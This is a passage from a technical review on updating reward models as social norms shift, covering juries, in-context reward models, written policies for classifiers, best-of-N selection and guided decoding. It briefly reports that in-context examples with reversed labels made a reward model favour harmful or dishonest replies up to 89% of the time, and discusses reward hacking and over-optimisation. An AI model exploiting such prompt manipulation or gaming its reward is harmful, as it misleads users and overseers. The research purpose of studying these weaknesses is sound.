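These results are weak evidence about real changes in norms. The weights largely determine which answer scores higher in each period, as Freedman acknowledges for juries with similar members. For an average 16th-century traditionalist, the answer that refuses women equal rights scores 7.2 and the one that grants them unconditionally scores −4.0. For an average 21st-century progressive, the scores are −3.6 and 5.1. The experiment does show that 20 choices are enough to recover six weights fairly well, if people choose as the formula assumes and the bases are the right ones.

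### How closely a jury can follow the population

In the experiment, the juries came from periods centuries apart. For regular use, Freedman proposes a sliding-window jury, which keeps only the annotators recruited during the last ω time steps. The proposal comes with a limit on the distance between the jury and the current population. Each person counts as a direction in the space of weights, because doubling all of someone's weights leaves their rankings unchanged. The distance is the smallest average amount by which the jurors' directions would have to move for the jury to match the population. If the population moves by at most δ per step, then

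distance ≤ estimation error + sampling error + (ω − 1) × δ/2.

The last term is the staleness from the *du* example, where a drift of 2 points and a window of 12 months gave 11 × 2/2 = 11 points. Jurors recruited j steps ago came from a population at most j × δ away from today's, and averaging j × δ over j from 0 to ω − 1 gives this term.

Estimation error is the average gap between jurors' fitted and true directions. Asking each juror more questions removes it, but recruiting more jurors doesn't. This conflicts with the advice for measuring a single norm, which is to have more people judge fewer pairs each. A jury needs many people and enough answers from each to fit all the weights.

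Sampling error arises because a limited jury never matches the whole population. At Freedman's expected rate, halving this error with six bases takes more than 32 times as many jurors, whereas halving the sampling error of a single percentage takes four times as many votes. The guarantee improves slowly because the jury has to reproduce the full range of combinations of values, including rare ones.

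The formula also leaves out error that comes from the bases themselves. It represents each person by the weights that fit best within the existing bases. If those bases can't describe what someone cares about, the jury could vote differently from the population even when the distance is zero.

### What fixed bases cannot express

Suppose that when the developer learned the bases, everyone in Stockholm who valued courtesy also valued titles, in the same proportion. The data would then support only one basis, equal to formality plus 0.39 times the use of a title. The old annotators have a weight of 1 on this basis. No weight can represent a later annotator who likes courtesy but prefers *du*. A weight of −1 would give the right score gap for the letters, but it would also make the curt refusal score higher than the courteous one.

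More votes from the new annotators would not solve the problem. With equal numbers of votes on letters and refusals, and no penalty on the weights, the best fit is about −0.26. That gives *du* a 59% chance, although the true share is 80%, and the courteous refusal a 44% chance, although the true share is 73%. Enlarging the jury wouldn't help either, because every new juror would have the same distortion.

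The witchcraft question may show a similar failure. The simulated 20th-century jury voted for punishment because the traditionalists' weights on purity, authority and loyalty favoured the answers that condemned witches. Most real 20th-century traditionalists would have objected that witches don't exist, even if they valued purity as much as people did in 1550. None of the six dimensions separates this factual belief from moral judgement.

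Freedman's simulation can't measure how serious this problem is, because it used the same six dimensions to generate the annotators' choices and as the bases for fitting them, instead of learning the bases from data. A harder test would be to learn the bases from one decade's survey answers and check how well they predict people's answers twenty years later. Freedman plans to use historical polls in future simulations.

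A developer can look for missing bases by holding back some of the new participants' votes. If the fitted weights predict these much less accurately than they predicted the original annotators' held-back votes, the bases probably lack something, and the developer should learn new ones. The selection should include new questions as well as the original ones, because a concern that arose later may not affect any of the original questions, and reusing only those could hide the problem.

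### When a norm changes suddenly

Averages over time suit gradual drift better than sudden change. Suppose the share preferring *du* stays at 50% for years and then jumps to 70%, perhaps after a well-known official announces that he will use it with everyone. With equal numbers of votes each month, and ignoring chance, the estimates would rise like this:

| Method | After 1 month | After 3 months | After 12 months |
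|---|---|---|---|
| 3-month window | 56.7% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 12-month window | 51.7% | 55.0% | 70.0% |
| Discount, γ = 0.5 | 60.0% | 67.5% | 70.0% |
| Discount, γ = 0.95 | 51.0% | 52.9% | 59.2% |

A long memory works best when opinion hardly moves, but it is therefore the slowest to respond when opinion jumps. Once the developer has used the anchor set to confirm a jump, it can discard earlier votes on that norm and keep the long memory for everything else. With 100 votes a month, a jump of 20 points is about 2.8 standard errors when the first month after the jump is compared with the month before, so the developer would probably notice it quickly. A jump of 10 points is only 1.4 standard errors, so the developer might need several more months of votes to tell it from chance. In the meantime, a moderate discount on older votes at least moves the estimate in the right direction.

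## Can new norms be supplied as text or examples instead of by training?

The methods described so far all change parameters in a reward model, even if only the six weights of a new juror. A developer could instead leave every model unchanged and put the new norm in a prompt, as example judgements or written guidance. The evidence on this approach is again indirect. Researchers have reversed labels, switched between groups of people and rewritten policies, but they haven't followed a real norm as it changed.

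### Example judgements in the prompt

In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) gave two existing reward models example judgements before each test question. The examples did not improve the models' accuracy, so the researchers trained a reward model, ICRM, to use them.

ICRM reads a set of labelled preference pairs and then gives each output two numbers, a utility u and a confidence s. For outputs A and B, the estimated chance that people prefer A is

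μ = sigmoid(u(A) − u(B)).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, except that the scores now depend on the examples. The confidence numbers combine into

τ = softplus(s(A)) + softplus(s(B)) + 1, where softplus(z) = ln(1 + e^z).

μ and τ define a Beta distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a probability. If μ is 0.8, raising τ from 3 to 63 reduces the standard deviation from 20 percentage points to 5.

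The training loss rewards the model for giving the preferred output a high probability, but it also penalises distributions that differ from complete uncertainty. The penalty has weight λ/N, where N is the number of examples, so it matters less when the model has seen more of them. For a pair whose label never varies, the loss is lowest at

μ = (1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ).

With the researchers' preferred λ of 0.1, this is 92% for one example and 99.4% for 16. Without the penalty, the loss would keep pushing μ towards 100%.

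To check whether ICRM follows the balance of its examples, the researchers reversed the labels on 0% to 100% of them, in steps of 10 points, and counted how often the model chose the reversed side on new pairs about moral dilemmas. Ideally, reversing 30% of the labels would make it choose the reversed side 30% of the time. The average difference from this ideal was 9.9 percentage points with 8 examples and 7.6 with 64, compared with 27 for choosing at random. The penalty seems to be essential, because versions trained without it had errors of 25 to 28 points in a similar test.

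This test doesn't quite measure whether a reward model has been updated correctly. If 80% of Swedes prefer *du* to a title, the model should give *du* an 80% chance of being preferred in every pair of letters, and so always rank it first. But a model could do well on the test by ranking *du* first in 80% of the pairs and the title first in the rest.

When the researchers reversed every label, so that the examples favoured harmful or dishonest replies, ICRM followed the reversed labels up to 89% of the time on tests of safety and helpfulness. A developer could therefore use examples to reverse an outdated judgement, but anyone else who gained access to the prompt could also use examples to reverse the model's judgements.

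The examples also have to cover norms that haven't changed. On RM-Bench, a general benchmark, ICRM's accuracy was 60.5% with one example and 70.8% with 64, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model scored 70.2% without any examples. In another test, the researchers mixed examples that favoured answering a request with examples that favoured refusing. A larger share of examples that favoured answering made ICRM better at recognising when to answer and worse at recognising when to refuse. This resembles forgetting, but the developer can undo it by changing the examples.

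### Why response times can help

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) argue in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that votes alone are not enough when the examples come from people unlike those in the training data. They analyse a simplified version of the transformer, the network type behind most language models. It codes each vote as +1 or −1, multiplies it by the difference in features between the two outputs, averages the results over the examples, and applies a fixed matrix learned in training.

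The difficulty is that the average vote doesn't grow in proportion to the reward gap:

average vote = tanh(gap / 2).

The average vote is 0.60 for a gap of 1.39, but only 0.88 for a gap twice as large, 2.78. Multiplying the average vote by 2.31 recovers the first gap but gives 2.04 for the second. When outputs differ in several features, such errors can also put them in the wrong order.

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference, so response times carry information about its strength. Sun and colleagues use a standard model from psychology in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option. In this model,

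average time = tanh(gap / 2) / (2 × gap).

Dividing the average vote by the average time cancels the tanh term, which leaves

gap = ½ × average vote / average time.

In the model's units, the average times for the two gaps are 0.216 and 0.159, and the formula correctly returns 1.39 and 2.78.

The researchers tested this in simulations and on 42 people's real choices between foods. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which read 16 examples per person in the food test.

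| Data | Votes only, familiar people (%) | Votes only, unfamiliar people (%) | Votes and times, familiar people (%) | Votes and times, unfamiliar people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 92.5 | 69.4 | 90.5 | 87.5 |
| Food choices | 67.5 | 63.1 | 71.0 | 70.5 |

Response times clearly help with unfamiliar people here, but Sun and colleagues go too far in calling adaptation from votes alone "fundamentally impossible". Their proof covers only models that apply a fixed linear step to the average. Fitting Bradley–Terry weights directly to a person's votes can recover the strength of their preferences, and did so fairly well for Freedman's simulated juries from 20 choices each. The response times therefore compensate more for a weakness of the network than for missing information in the votes.

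They are also hard to measure, as the researchers acknowledge. The time someone takes to compare two letters depends partly on how long the letters are and whether the person is interrupted.

### Describing people's values in words

A developer can describe what people value instead of giving examples. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well six models could use such descriptions to choose between two replies. Four were general language models acting as judges, and two were trained reward models. Each description of an invented user contained about 200 statements of values based on the World Values Survey and four statements about style, such as a preference for short answers.

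With the full description, the best model chose correctly just under 75% of the time. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was over 99%, partly because the researchers kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 made no mistakes under those conditions. But the full description also contained the relevant statements, so the models evidently had trouble finding or applying them among all the others. A developer should probably supply only the norms that matter for each request. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle long descriptions better.

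Without a description, the models also tended to favour secular replies over traditional ones. When one reply matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style, they favoured style by about 33 percentage points on average, and they still favoured it when the description had four statements of each kind. The bias towards style might not matter for *du*, which is largely a question of style, but it would matter if the norm that changed was about what advice to give.

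### Written norms for the generator

Norms can also be supplied to the generator as text. *Align on the Fly* (2023) proposes On-the-fly Preference Optimization, a method that keeps established legal and moral rules in an external store and uses them to guide a language model without further training. The developer updates the system by editing the store. The paper reports that the method works on questions about law and morality. But someone has to write the rules down first. This is easy for a law, which has a text and a date, but much harder for unwritten rules, such as those about when a Swede could say *ni*.

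*NORMCRAFT* trains a separate model to write norms for a frozen generator, so it doesn't require a written rule for every situation. The researchers started with 610 statements of norms from 124 countries and regions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned these into 1,290 scenarios in which someone was about to act, had followed the norm or had broken it. The norm writer, a language model with 9 billion parameters, then learned to infer the norm from each scenario.

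The next table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter generator on SafeWorld, a set of 483 questions about cultural situations. The first column of figures gives the share of answers that included at least one expected norm. The second gives the average share of an answer's claims about norms that matched the expected ones.

| Method | Answers with an expected norm (%) | Matching claims (%) |
|---|---|---|
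| Generator alone | 52.4 | 31.7 |
| Generator with norms retrieved by keyword | 50.9 | 30.8 |
| Fine-tuned generator | 58.8 | 39.1 |
| Untrained norm writer | 72.7 | 43.4 |
| Untrained norm writer with three examples | 74.1 | 49.3 |
| Trained norm writer | 76.8 | 53.2 |

Most of the gain came from having a separate model write out the norms rather than from training that model. The norm writer is more than twice as large as the generator and may simply know more. A language model graded these answers. When two people checked the answers to 50 of the questions, the untrained norm writer with examples scored slightly higher than the trained one, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

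Retrieval didn't help, but this was a weak test of a rule store because the retrieved norms came from the norm writer's training data, which may not have covered the situations in SafeWorld.

A trained norm writer stores its norms in its parameters, so it can go out of date just as a reward model can. A norm writer trained in Stockholm in 1960 would still recommend addressing people by title in 1980. The developer would have to retrain it, or use an untrained writer and replace its examples. According to the paper, a wrong norm can also affect the final answer, and the system has no explicit way to resolve conflicts between norms. That could be a problem if the writer produced both an old norm and its replacement.

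One result supports leaving the generator unchanged. Fine-tuning the generator on open-ended answers about norms lowered its accuracy on multiple-choice social studies questions from 94.0% to 83.5%. Pairing a frozen generator with the trained norm writer raised accuracy to 97.7%.

### Safety classifiers that read a policy

Some developers already use written rules in this way to detect unsafe content. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two classifiers that read a policy and a piece of content, reason about how the policy applies, and give a verdict. OpenAI uses a similar tool internally and says updating policies with it is faster than retraining a classifier. OpenAI often launches a new model under strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks.

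OpenAI gives two limitations. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate, and reasoning through a policy takes time and computation. In some launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computation. To limit the time and computation required, OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to select which content gets the slower check.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model classified 46.3% of test items correctly, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning. This measure is strict because an item counts only if the model gets it right under several policies at once. A model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven policies, with independent errors, would score about 48%. The report also warns that the model's written reasoning can misrepresent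 the policy it is supposed to apply, so an auditor can't rely on it alone.

A policy can also conflict with what a model has already learned. *LPG* (2026) took content that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a general language model, switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% if it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised safety classifier, did so in only 36%. Its training may have taught it what violations usually look like, so it relied less on the policy it was given. Similarly, a model may still favour titles after a developer deletes the instruction to use them. Stating that *du* is now polite may work better.

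Some classifiers allow only limited policy changes without retraining. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) describes Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, as having 14 fixed categories. A developer can exempt a category, but changing the policy's structure requires retraining.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests whether a classifier follows its policy by presenting the same image under two policies that require opposite verdicts and giving credit only if the model gets both right. A developer in Stockholm could do the same with the clerk's letters, using guidance from 1960 and 1980. A reward model that preferred *du* under both would be relying on its training, even though its answer for 1980 was correct.

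### Text, examples or training?

Editing a prompt is faster than fine-tuning because the change can take effect with the next request. Confirming that the norm has changed takes just as long, though, and the developer still has to test the new scores before using them.

Text is also easier to audit. Anyone can read a written norm, see when it changed and restore the previous version. Examples are less clear, because someone reading 64 pairs of letters may not be able to tell whether the objection is to titles, formality or long sentences. With either method, the developer has to check the model's behaviour, since the prompt shows only what the model received. The developer should also restrict who can edit the norms, because a small edit can reverse judgements about safety. A published constitution could perhaps set limits on such changes.

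Putting examples in the prompt can take much more computation per request than using a fine-tuned model. Suppose each example has 400 tokens, so 64 examples have 25,600. Fine-tuning on 10,000 pairs of the same length would process 4 million tokens, and training on a token takes about three times as much computation as reading one, because it also requires computing gradients. After scoring about 470 outputs, the reward model would have used more computation to read examples than fine-tuning would have taken. With 16 candidates per request, it would reach that point after about 30 requests. If every request uses the same examples, the developer can avoid most of this computation by processing them once and storing the result. A norm written as a single sentence adds very little computation, unless the model has to reason at length about how to apply it.

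Fine-tuning has a clearer advantage for tacit norms, which people follow without being able to state them. Around 1967, many Swedes didn't know which form of address to use, so nobody could have written an accurate rule, but they could still have chosen between two letters. A handful of examples can convey part of such a norm, but thousands of judgements can cover many more combinations of speaker, listener and setting. Consistent with this, OpenAI found that classifiers trained on many labels can outperform a model that reads a written policy, although that model may also have misapplied the policy.

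Written guidance suits changes that people can state clearly, such as a new law, a new meaning for a word or an employer's announcement that everyone should say *du*. It also suits norms that differ between known groups, since the developer can use one set of instructions for Sweden and another for Swedish speakers in Finland. Examples are more useful when people agree in their choices but can't explain them, especially if the developer has only a few dozen judgements. Fine-tuning is better for gradual changes in the balance of opinion, for tacit norms and for systems that handle many requests.

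After a sudden change, a developer can also use written guidance as a temporary correction while a new panel votes, then fine-tune the reward model once there are enough judgements. The developer should then remove the guidance and test the scores again, because if both corrections stay in place, the reward model may give *du* well over the 80% chance that the panel's votes support.

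## How far can an updated reward change the output of a frozen generator?

How much users notice of an updated reward model depends mostly on how often the frozen generator already writes what the new norm favours.

### Choosing between finished drafts

Best-of-N selection returns the highest-scoring of N independent drafts. Suppose the Stockholm generator uses *du* in 20% of its drafts of letters to directors and the title in the rest, and the reward model always ranks letters as the majority of the latest panel would. With 16 drafts and the old reward model, a user receives *du* only if every draft uses it, which almost never happens. After the update, the user receives *du* unless every draft uses the title, which has a probability of 0.8^16, or about 3%. The update therefore raises the share of letters with *du* from almost none to about 97%, although the generator still uses it in only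 20% of drafts.

Best-of-N selection produces more *du* than the panel's 80% support would suggest, because it uses only the order of the scores. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) discuss a softer version that picks one of the N drafts at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(score / β). A small β gives almost the same results as ordinary best-of-N selection, while a large β makes all N drafts nearly equally likely to be picked.

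Both methods are practical stand-ins for an ideal distribution, in which

probability of an output ∝ generator's probability × exp(reward / β).

(The sign ∝ means "is proportional to".) Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, prove that a distribution of this form maximises

average reward − β × divergence from the generator.

The divergence measures how far the new distribution has moved. It is the average, over outputs drawn from the new distribution, of the natural logarithm of how many times likelier each output has become. Standard RLHF trains the generator towards the same target, so in principle either method could give users the same letters.

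With only two forms of address, the formula multiplies the generator's odds of *du* by exp(gap / β). The generator's original odds are 1 to 4. With the new gap of 1.39 and β = 1, the multiplier is 4, so half the letters use *du*. With β = 0.35, the multiplier is about 52, and 93% of them use it.

Best-of-N selection has no β, but N plays a similar role. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) analyses the usual formula for its divergence as an upper limit:

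divergence ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N.

For 16 drafts, the limit on the divergence is 1.83, so a typical selected letter is about six times as likely as before selection. Doubling the number of drafts raises the limit by less than 0.7. The true divergence is lower if the generator tends to repeat itself, and zero if it always writes the same letter.

### When the generator rarely writes *du*

The 97% figure is for a generator that was never trained on the old reward, but developers often train a generator against a reward model before releasing it. Suppose the developer in Stockholm did this in the early 1960s, with a reward gap of 1.39 in favour of the title and β = 0.35. If the training reached its target, it divided the odds of *du* by 52 and cut the share of drafts using *du* from 20% to about 0.5%.

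Best-of-16 selection with a perfectly updated reward model now returns *du* only about 7% of the time. For a 90% chance of at least one draft that uses *du*, the system would need about 485 drafts per request, compared with 11 for the generator that writes *du* 20% of the time.

A better selection rule or a jury that votes on the drafts wouldn't help, because neither can return a letter that the generator hasn't written. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use the fact that best-of-N selection makes any output at most N times as likely. They also prove that if the desired distribution makes some outputs M times as likely as the generator does, a method that only draws and scores drafts can need roughly M of them, even with a perfect reward model. The divergence formula also implies that many drafts are needed. Raising *du*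 from 0.5% to 90% takes a divergence of about 4.5, which requires at least about 240 drafts.

Even exact sampling from the ideal distribution would not fully solve the problem. The old reward divided the odds of *du* by 52. With the same β, the new reward multiplies them by 52, which only undoes the earlier training and returns the share of *du* to 20%. To reach 93%, the developer would have to halve β, which would also make the system twice as sensitive to every other difference in score, including mistaken ones.

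An average share can also be misleading. If the generator always writes *du* for one prompt in five and never for the other four, its overall share is 20%, but selection can't raise it. The developer therefore needs to measure the share for each kind of prompt. If 1,000 drafts for a prompt contain no *du*, the true share could still be as high as about 0.3%, but even then the developer would need about 770 drafts for a 90% chance of getting at least one with *du*. Adding an instruction to the prompt may raise the share with less computation than generating extra drafts.

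### Steering the generator word by word

Guided decoding can sometimes get round the shortage of good drafts. A language model writes one token at a time, and in a Swedish letter that begins *Vill* ("would"), the next word settles the form of address. Instead of waiting for 485 complete letters, the system can change the probabilities at that point. A typical rule, in the form that Chittepu and colleagues give, is

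score of a word = log(generator's probability) + w × reward of the text so far, including that word,

where w controls the strength of the guidance. If *du* has a probability of 0.5% here, multiplying its odds by about 2,750 brings it to 93%, and the system writes only one letter.

Reward models learn from complete outputs, so they may misjudge the "reward of the text so far". The exact weight for a word would be the average of exp(reward / β) over everything the generator might write after it, but the number of possible continuations grows exponentially with the remaining length, as Khalaf and colleagues point out. Developers therefore often train a second model, here called the guide, to predict from an unfinished output the reward that the finished text will receive.

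The formula weights each opening by the average of exp(reward/β), so a guide that predicts the average final reward would undervalue openings that sometimes lead to excellent letters. Suppose an opening leads equally often to a reward of 0 and a reward of 1. With β = 0.35, the exact weight is the average of exp(0) and exp(1/0.35), which is 9.2, but using the average reward of 0.5 gives a weight of 4.2.

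*Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains such a guide in two rounds. In the first, the frozen generator writes four outputs for each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the guide learns to predict the final score from every position in the text. In the second, the guide steers the generator while it writes the training outputs, because the guide would otherwise have seen little of the text it steers towards.

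In a test on summaries, guidance raised the average reward from 3.2 to 4.3. An existing method that uses no guide and applies the reward model directly to unfinished text reached 3.55. The guide learned to predict this same kind of score, so higher rewards don't necessarily mean better summaries. In a separate dialogue test, GPT-4 preferred the guided replies to the unguided ones 77.5% of the time.

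The developer has to retrain a guide after every update to the reward model, because the guide learned from the old model's scores and will otherwise keep steering the generator towards titles. Retraining takes no new human judgements. The developer can score stored outputs with the updated reward model, and those outputs still represent the generator because it hasn't changed. But if the generator writes *du* 0.5% of the time, 10,000 stored letters contain only about 47 examples for the guide to learn from. Applying the reward model directly avoids the retraining but somewhat lowers quality.

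Guided decoding also has a coverage limit. To save time, the system evaluates only the words to which the generator assigns the highest probability at each step. If *du* is not among them, the guide never evaluates it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't find outputs entirely outside what the generator typically writes.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation*, avoid the guide in another way. Their system writes a few drafts, keeps the best, cuts it at a random place and has the generator write a new ending. The system keeps the new version if it scores higher, and otherwise keeps it with probability exp((new score − old score) / β), after putting the scores on a common scale for the prompt. This rule preserves the ideal distribution and uses only scores of complete drafts, so an updated reward model takes effect immediately.

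The method raised a raw language model's score on a test of following instructions from 8.8 to 44.5. That model had never learned to follow instructions, so it had a lot of room to improve. The letters still have the same problem as before, because the cut has to come before the form of address, and the generator then has only a 0.5% chance of writing *du*.

### Selection and training with a cultural reward model

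The examples so far assumed a reward model that always ranks letters correctly. Yuan and colleagues tested selection with real reward models. They had six small generators write 16 answers to each question, then had each reward model choose among the first 8 or all 16. One test was their own NormCompass, with 222 social situations and scores from 1 to 5. The other used 1,870 questions from CultureForest, on which a separate model checks each answer against three cultural norms.

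The table shows averages over the six generators. The researchers tested seven general reward models, of which it includes four.

| Who chooses | NormCompass, 8 answers | NormCompass, 16 answers | CultureForest, 8 answers | CultureForest, 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3.60 | 3.60 | 56.93 | 56.93 |
| Cultural model, 0.6 billion parameters | 3.84 | 3.87 | 58.66 | 58.89 |
| Cultural model, 4 billion | 3.89 | 3.92 | 59.54 | 60.23 |
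| Skywork V2, 0.6 billion | 3.61 | 3.60 | 55.29 | 54.49 |
| Skywork V2, 4 billion | 3.70 | 3.71 | 56.01 | 55.37 |
| QRM, 27 billion | 3.79 | 3.80 | 56.68 | 56.23 |
| INF-ORM, 70 billion | 3.82 | 3.83 | 55.95 | 55.44 |

The cultural reward models improved both scores, and the improvement grew when they had more answers to choose from. The gains were modest, at about a third of a point on a five-point scale and 3.3 points out of 100. A reward model that prefers the wrong things can also make the output worse, even when the generator is frozen. On CultureForest, all seven general reward models did worse than random choice, and did worse with 16 answers than with 8.

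A further test suggests why. For each of 71 situations, a language model wrote one appropriate answer, one generic answer that left out the culturally decisive action, and one that did the opposite of what the norm requires. All three were similarly fluent and polite. General reward models could often tell the appropriate answer from the generic one but were much less reliable at telling it from the opposite. For example, the norm in the data for a farewell in a German office is to open a gift in front of the group, but the general models gave a higher score to thanking everyone warmly and opening it later in private. Outdated answers may often resemble the opposite answers, since a letter that addresses the director by title is still fluent and courteous after the norm has changed.

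Yuan and colleagues also trained three generators with the larger cultural reward model, and again with the Skywork model of the same size. Training favoured the above-average answers in each group of eight. In a third version, they added a reward from a model that is given the written norm and checks whether the generator's answer and explanation rely on it.

| Generator and test | Before | Skywork reward | Cultural reward | Cultural reward and norm check |
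|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, NormCompass | 3.27 | 3.52 | 3.69 | 3.86 |
| Qwen3-8B, NormCompass | 3.71 | 3.60 | 3.95 | 4.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, NormCompass | 2.29 | 2.77 | 3.02 | 3.09 |
| Qwen3-4B, CultureForest | 56.18 | 23.96 | 57.60 | 60.28 |
| Qwen3-8B, CultureForest | 60.07 | 29.39 | 60.08 | 58.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, CultureForest | 39.93 | 31.92 | 51.79 | 53.72 |

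Qwen3-8B is the only generator used in both experiments, so its results allow a rough comparison of selection and training. On NormCompass, selecting among 16 answers with the cultural reward raised its score from 3.60 to 3.80, and training raised it from 3.71 to 3.95. On CultureForest, selecting among 8 answers raised its score from 59.6 to 61.6, while training did not change it. The starting scores differ, so the generator probably ran under different settings, but selection compared well with training in these experiments.

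The contrast between selection and training is much sharper with the Skywork reward. Using the 4-billion-parameter reward model to choose among eight of Qwen3-8B's answers raised the CultureForest score slightly, from 59.6 to 60.5. Training the same generator on that reward model's scores cut the CultureForest score from 60.1 to 29.4. The drop is similar when the researchers count only valid outputs, so bad formatting doesn't explain it. Selection among eight answers can make any answer at most eight times as likely, but 880 steps of training can change a generator's output much more. This may be the best evidence in the study for keeping the generator fixed when the reward may be wrong.

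Part of the largest improvement from training came from better formatting. The DeepSeek generator gained 11.9 points on CultureForest with the cultural reward, but only 9.2 when the researchers counted valid outputs alone. Training with the cultural reward also lowered the quality of answers where the original generator had already clearly recognised the norm, though the norm check reduced this loss.

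None of this tests an update to the reward model. The norms came from three existing datasets, and the automatic grader, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, was given the relevant norm. If one of those norms was out of date, the reward model learned the outdated version and the test counted it as correct. The two people who checked the grades on 100 answers were also given the norm, so their agreement doesn't show that it was current.

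### When more selection makes the output worse

Choosing from more drafts can make the result worse because the highest score is often partly error. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. Suppose the drafts' quality and the reward model's errors follow bell curves of the same width. The highest-scoring of 16 drafts then appears about 2.5 standard deviations of quality better than average, but half of that lead is error.

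In this case selection still helps, but only half as much as the scores suggest. Quality can fall only if the largest errors are concentrated among the highest-scoring drafts. That can happen when the reward model scores unusual text that its training didn't cover.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) described the resulting rise and fall. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) shows it with a 3-billion-parameter generator and up to 512 drafts per question. As the number of drafts grew, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5%. On a collection of hard reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. The decline is easy to see because these questions have definite answers, but it would be harder to notice in the politeness of a letter.

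For norms, over-optimisation is a bigger problem when coverage is poor. Suppose one letter in 1,000 contains grotesque flattery of the director, and the updated reward model mistakenly scores such letters above all others. Among the rest, it correctly ranks letters that use *du* above those that use the title. The next table shows how often selection returns each kind of letter.

| Drafts per request | *Du*, if the generator writes it 20% of the time | *Du*, if the generator writes it 0.5% of the time | Flattery, with either generator |
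|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95.7% | 7.2% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 34.2% | 9.5% |
| 370 | 69.1% | 57.2% | 30.9% |
| 2,000 | 13.5% | 13.5% | 86.5% |

With the first generator, the developer can stop at about two dozen drafts and hardly ever see the flattery. With the second, no number of drafts works well. Selection yields at most about 57% *du*, and at that point nearly a third of the letters are grotesque. This is because a pool of drafts large enough to contain a rare good letter also contains the rare bad ones that the reward model overrates.

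Sriraman and Block express this trade-off as a limit on how much worse best-of-N selection can be than a desired distribution. They measure the loss in win rate, the share of comparisons with an ordinary draft that the selected one wins. Up to a constant factor,

loss ≤ N × ε × log(1/ε) + coverage term,

where ε is the share of ordinary pairs of drafts that the reward model ranks wrongly. The first part grows with N, and the coverage term shrinks. They also prove that no other way of choosing among drafts can do much better in the worst case, provided the developer picks N well.

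The guarantee is informative only if ε is far below 1/N. Chang and Chen's cultural reward model misranked about 16.5% of its test pairs. If its error rate on a generator's drafts were similar, N × ε would be 2.6 for 16 drafts, which is too large to be informative because a win rate can't fall by more than 1. But the guarantee covers the worst case, and Yuan and colleagues' cultural models did improve results with 16 drafts.

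Win rate also ignores how bad a losing letter is, so a slightly stiff letter counts the same as an insulting one. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) looks at average quality instead and constructs cases in which the loss from best-of-N selection grows with the square root of N. Sriraman and Block reply that win rate is closer to how people evaluate language models. That seems reasonable for everyday manners, but a developer worried about rare, serious offence should also look at average quality.

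### Choosing how hard to select

The simplest protection is to stop strengthening selection before quality falls. Khalaf and colleagues propose finding the best N, or the best β for the softer version, from a sample of drafts with both reward scores and trustworthy quality judgements. Their method relies on a theorem that, as selection gets stronger, true quality either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once.

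The theorem as stated covers any measure of true quality, which seems too broad. Suppose the top 0.01% of drafts by score are good, the rest of the top 1% are flawed, the next 29% are good and all others are poor. Picking the highest-scoring draft gives a good one 88% of the time with 10 drafts, about 10% of the time with 1,000 and nearly always with 100,000, so quality rises, falls and then rises again. Few developers would draw enough drafts to reach the second rise, and the method should still find the best number of drafts within the range they can use. But each update to the reward model changes its errors, so the developer has to look for the best number again.

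Sriraman and Block's remedy is to draw many drafts and return one at random from the best-scoring 1/M. With 512 drafts and M = 16, the system picks from the top 32. Quality then no longer falls as the developer adds drafts, but selection can make a given kind of output at most M times more frequent. If the generator writes *du* 0.5% of the time, 512 drafts contain about two or three such letters, so even if they all rank in the top 32, the system returns one about 8% of the time.

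Yu and colleagues penalise unusual drafts instead. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal state on ordinary outputs from the generator. The network makes small errors on familiar text and larger ones on strange text, so the system selects by

reward − λ × (the network's error).

With this penalty, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% with 512 drafts. On the hard reasoning tasks it was 11.0% with 512 drafts, much better than 1.7%. But selecting by the penalty alone, with no reward, gave 22.1%, so on those tasks the most ordinary answer was evidently a better choice than the one the reward model scored highest.

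That is a reason to be cautious about using the method for new norms. A generator that learned to write letters with titles would rarely write one with *du*, so the penalty would work against the change the developer wants. The network also imitates the reward model's internal state. Fine-tuning the reward model changes that state, so the developer would have to retrain the network after each update.

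### What a frozen generator makes easier

Training a generator on a reward model's scores changes the generator's outputs, so the reward model has to judge text unlike the text its annotators saw. *HPSv3++* collected new labels because a newer generator produced a different kind of image. A frozen generator removes that source of error. Its outputs for the same prompts stay the same from year to year, so the anchor set still contains typical outputs, and any change in the annotators' votes can't come from a change in the generator. The prompts that users send may still change.

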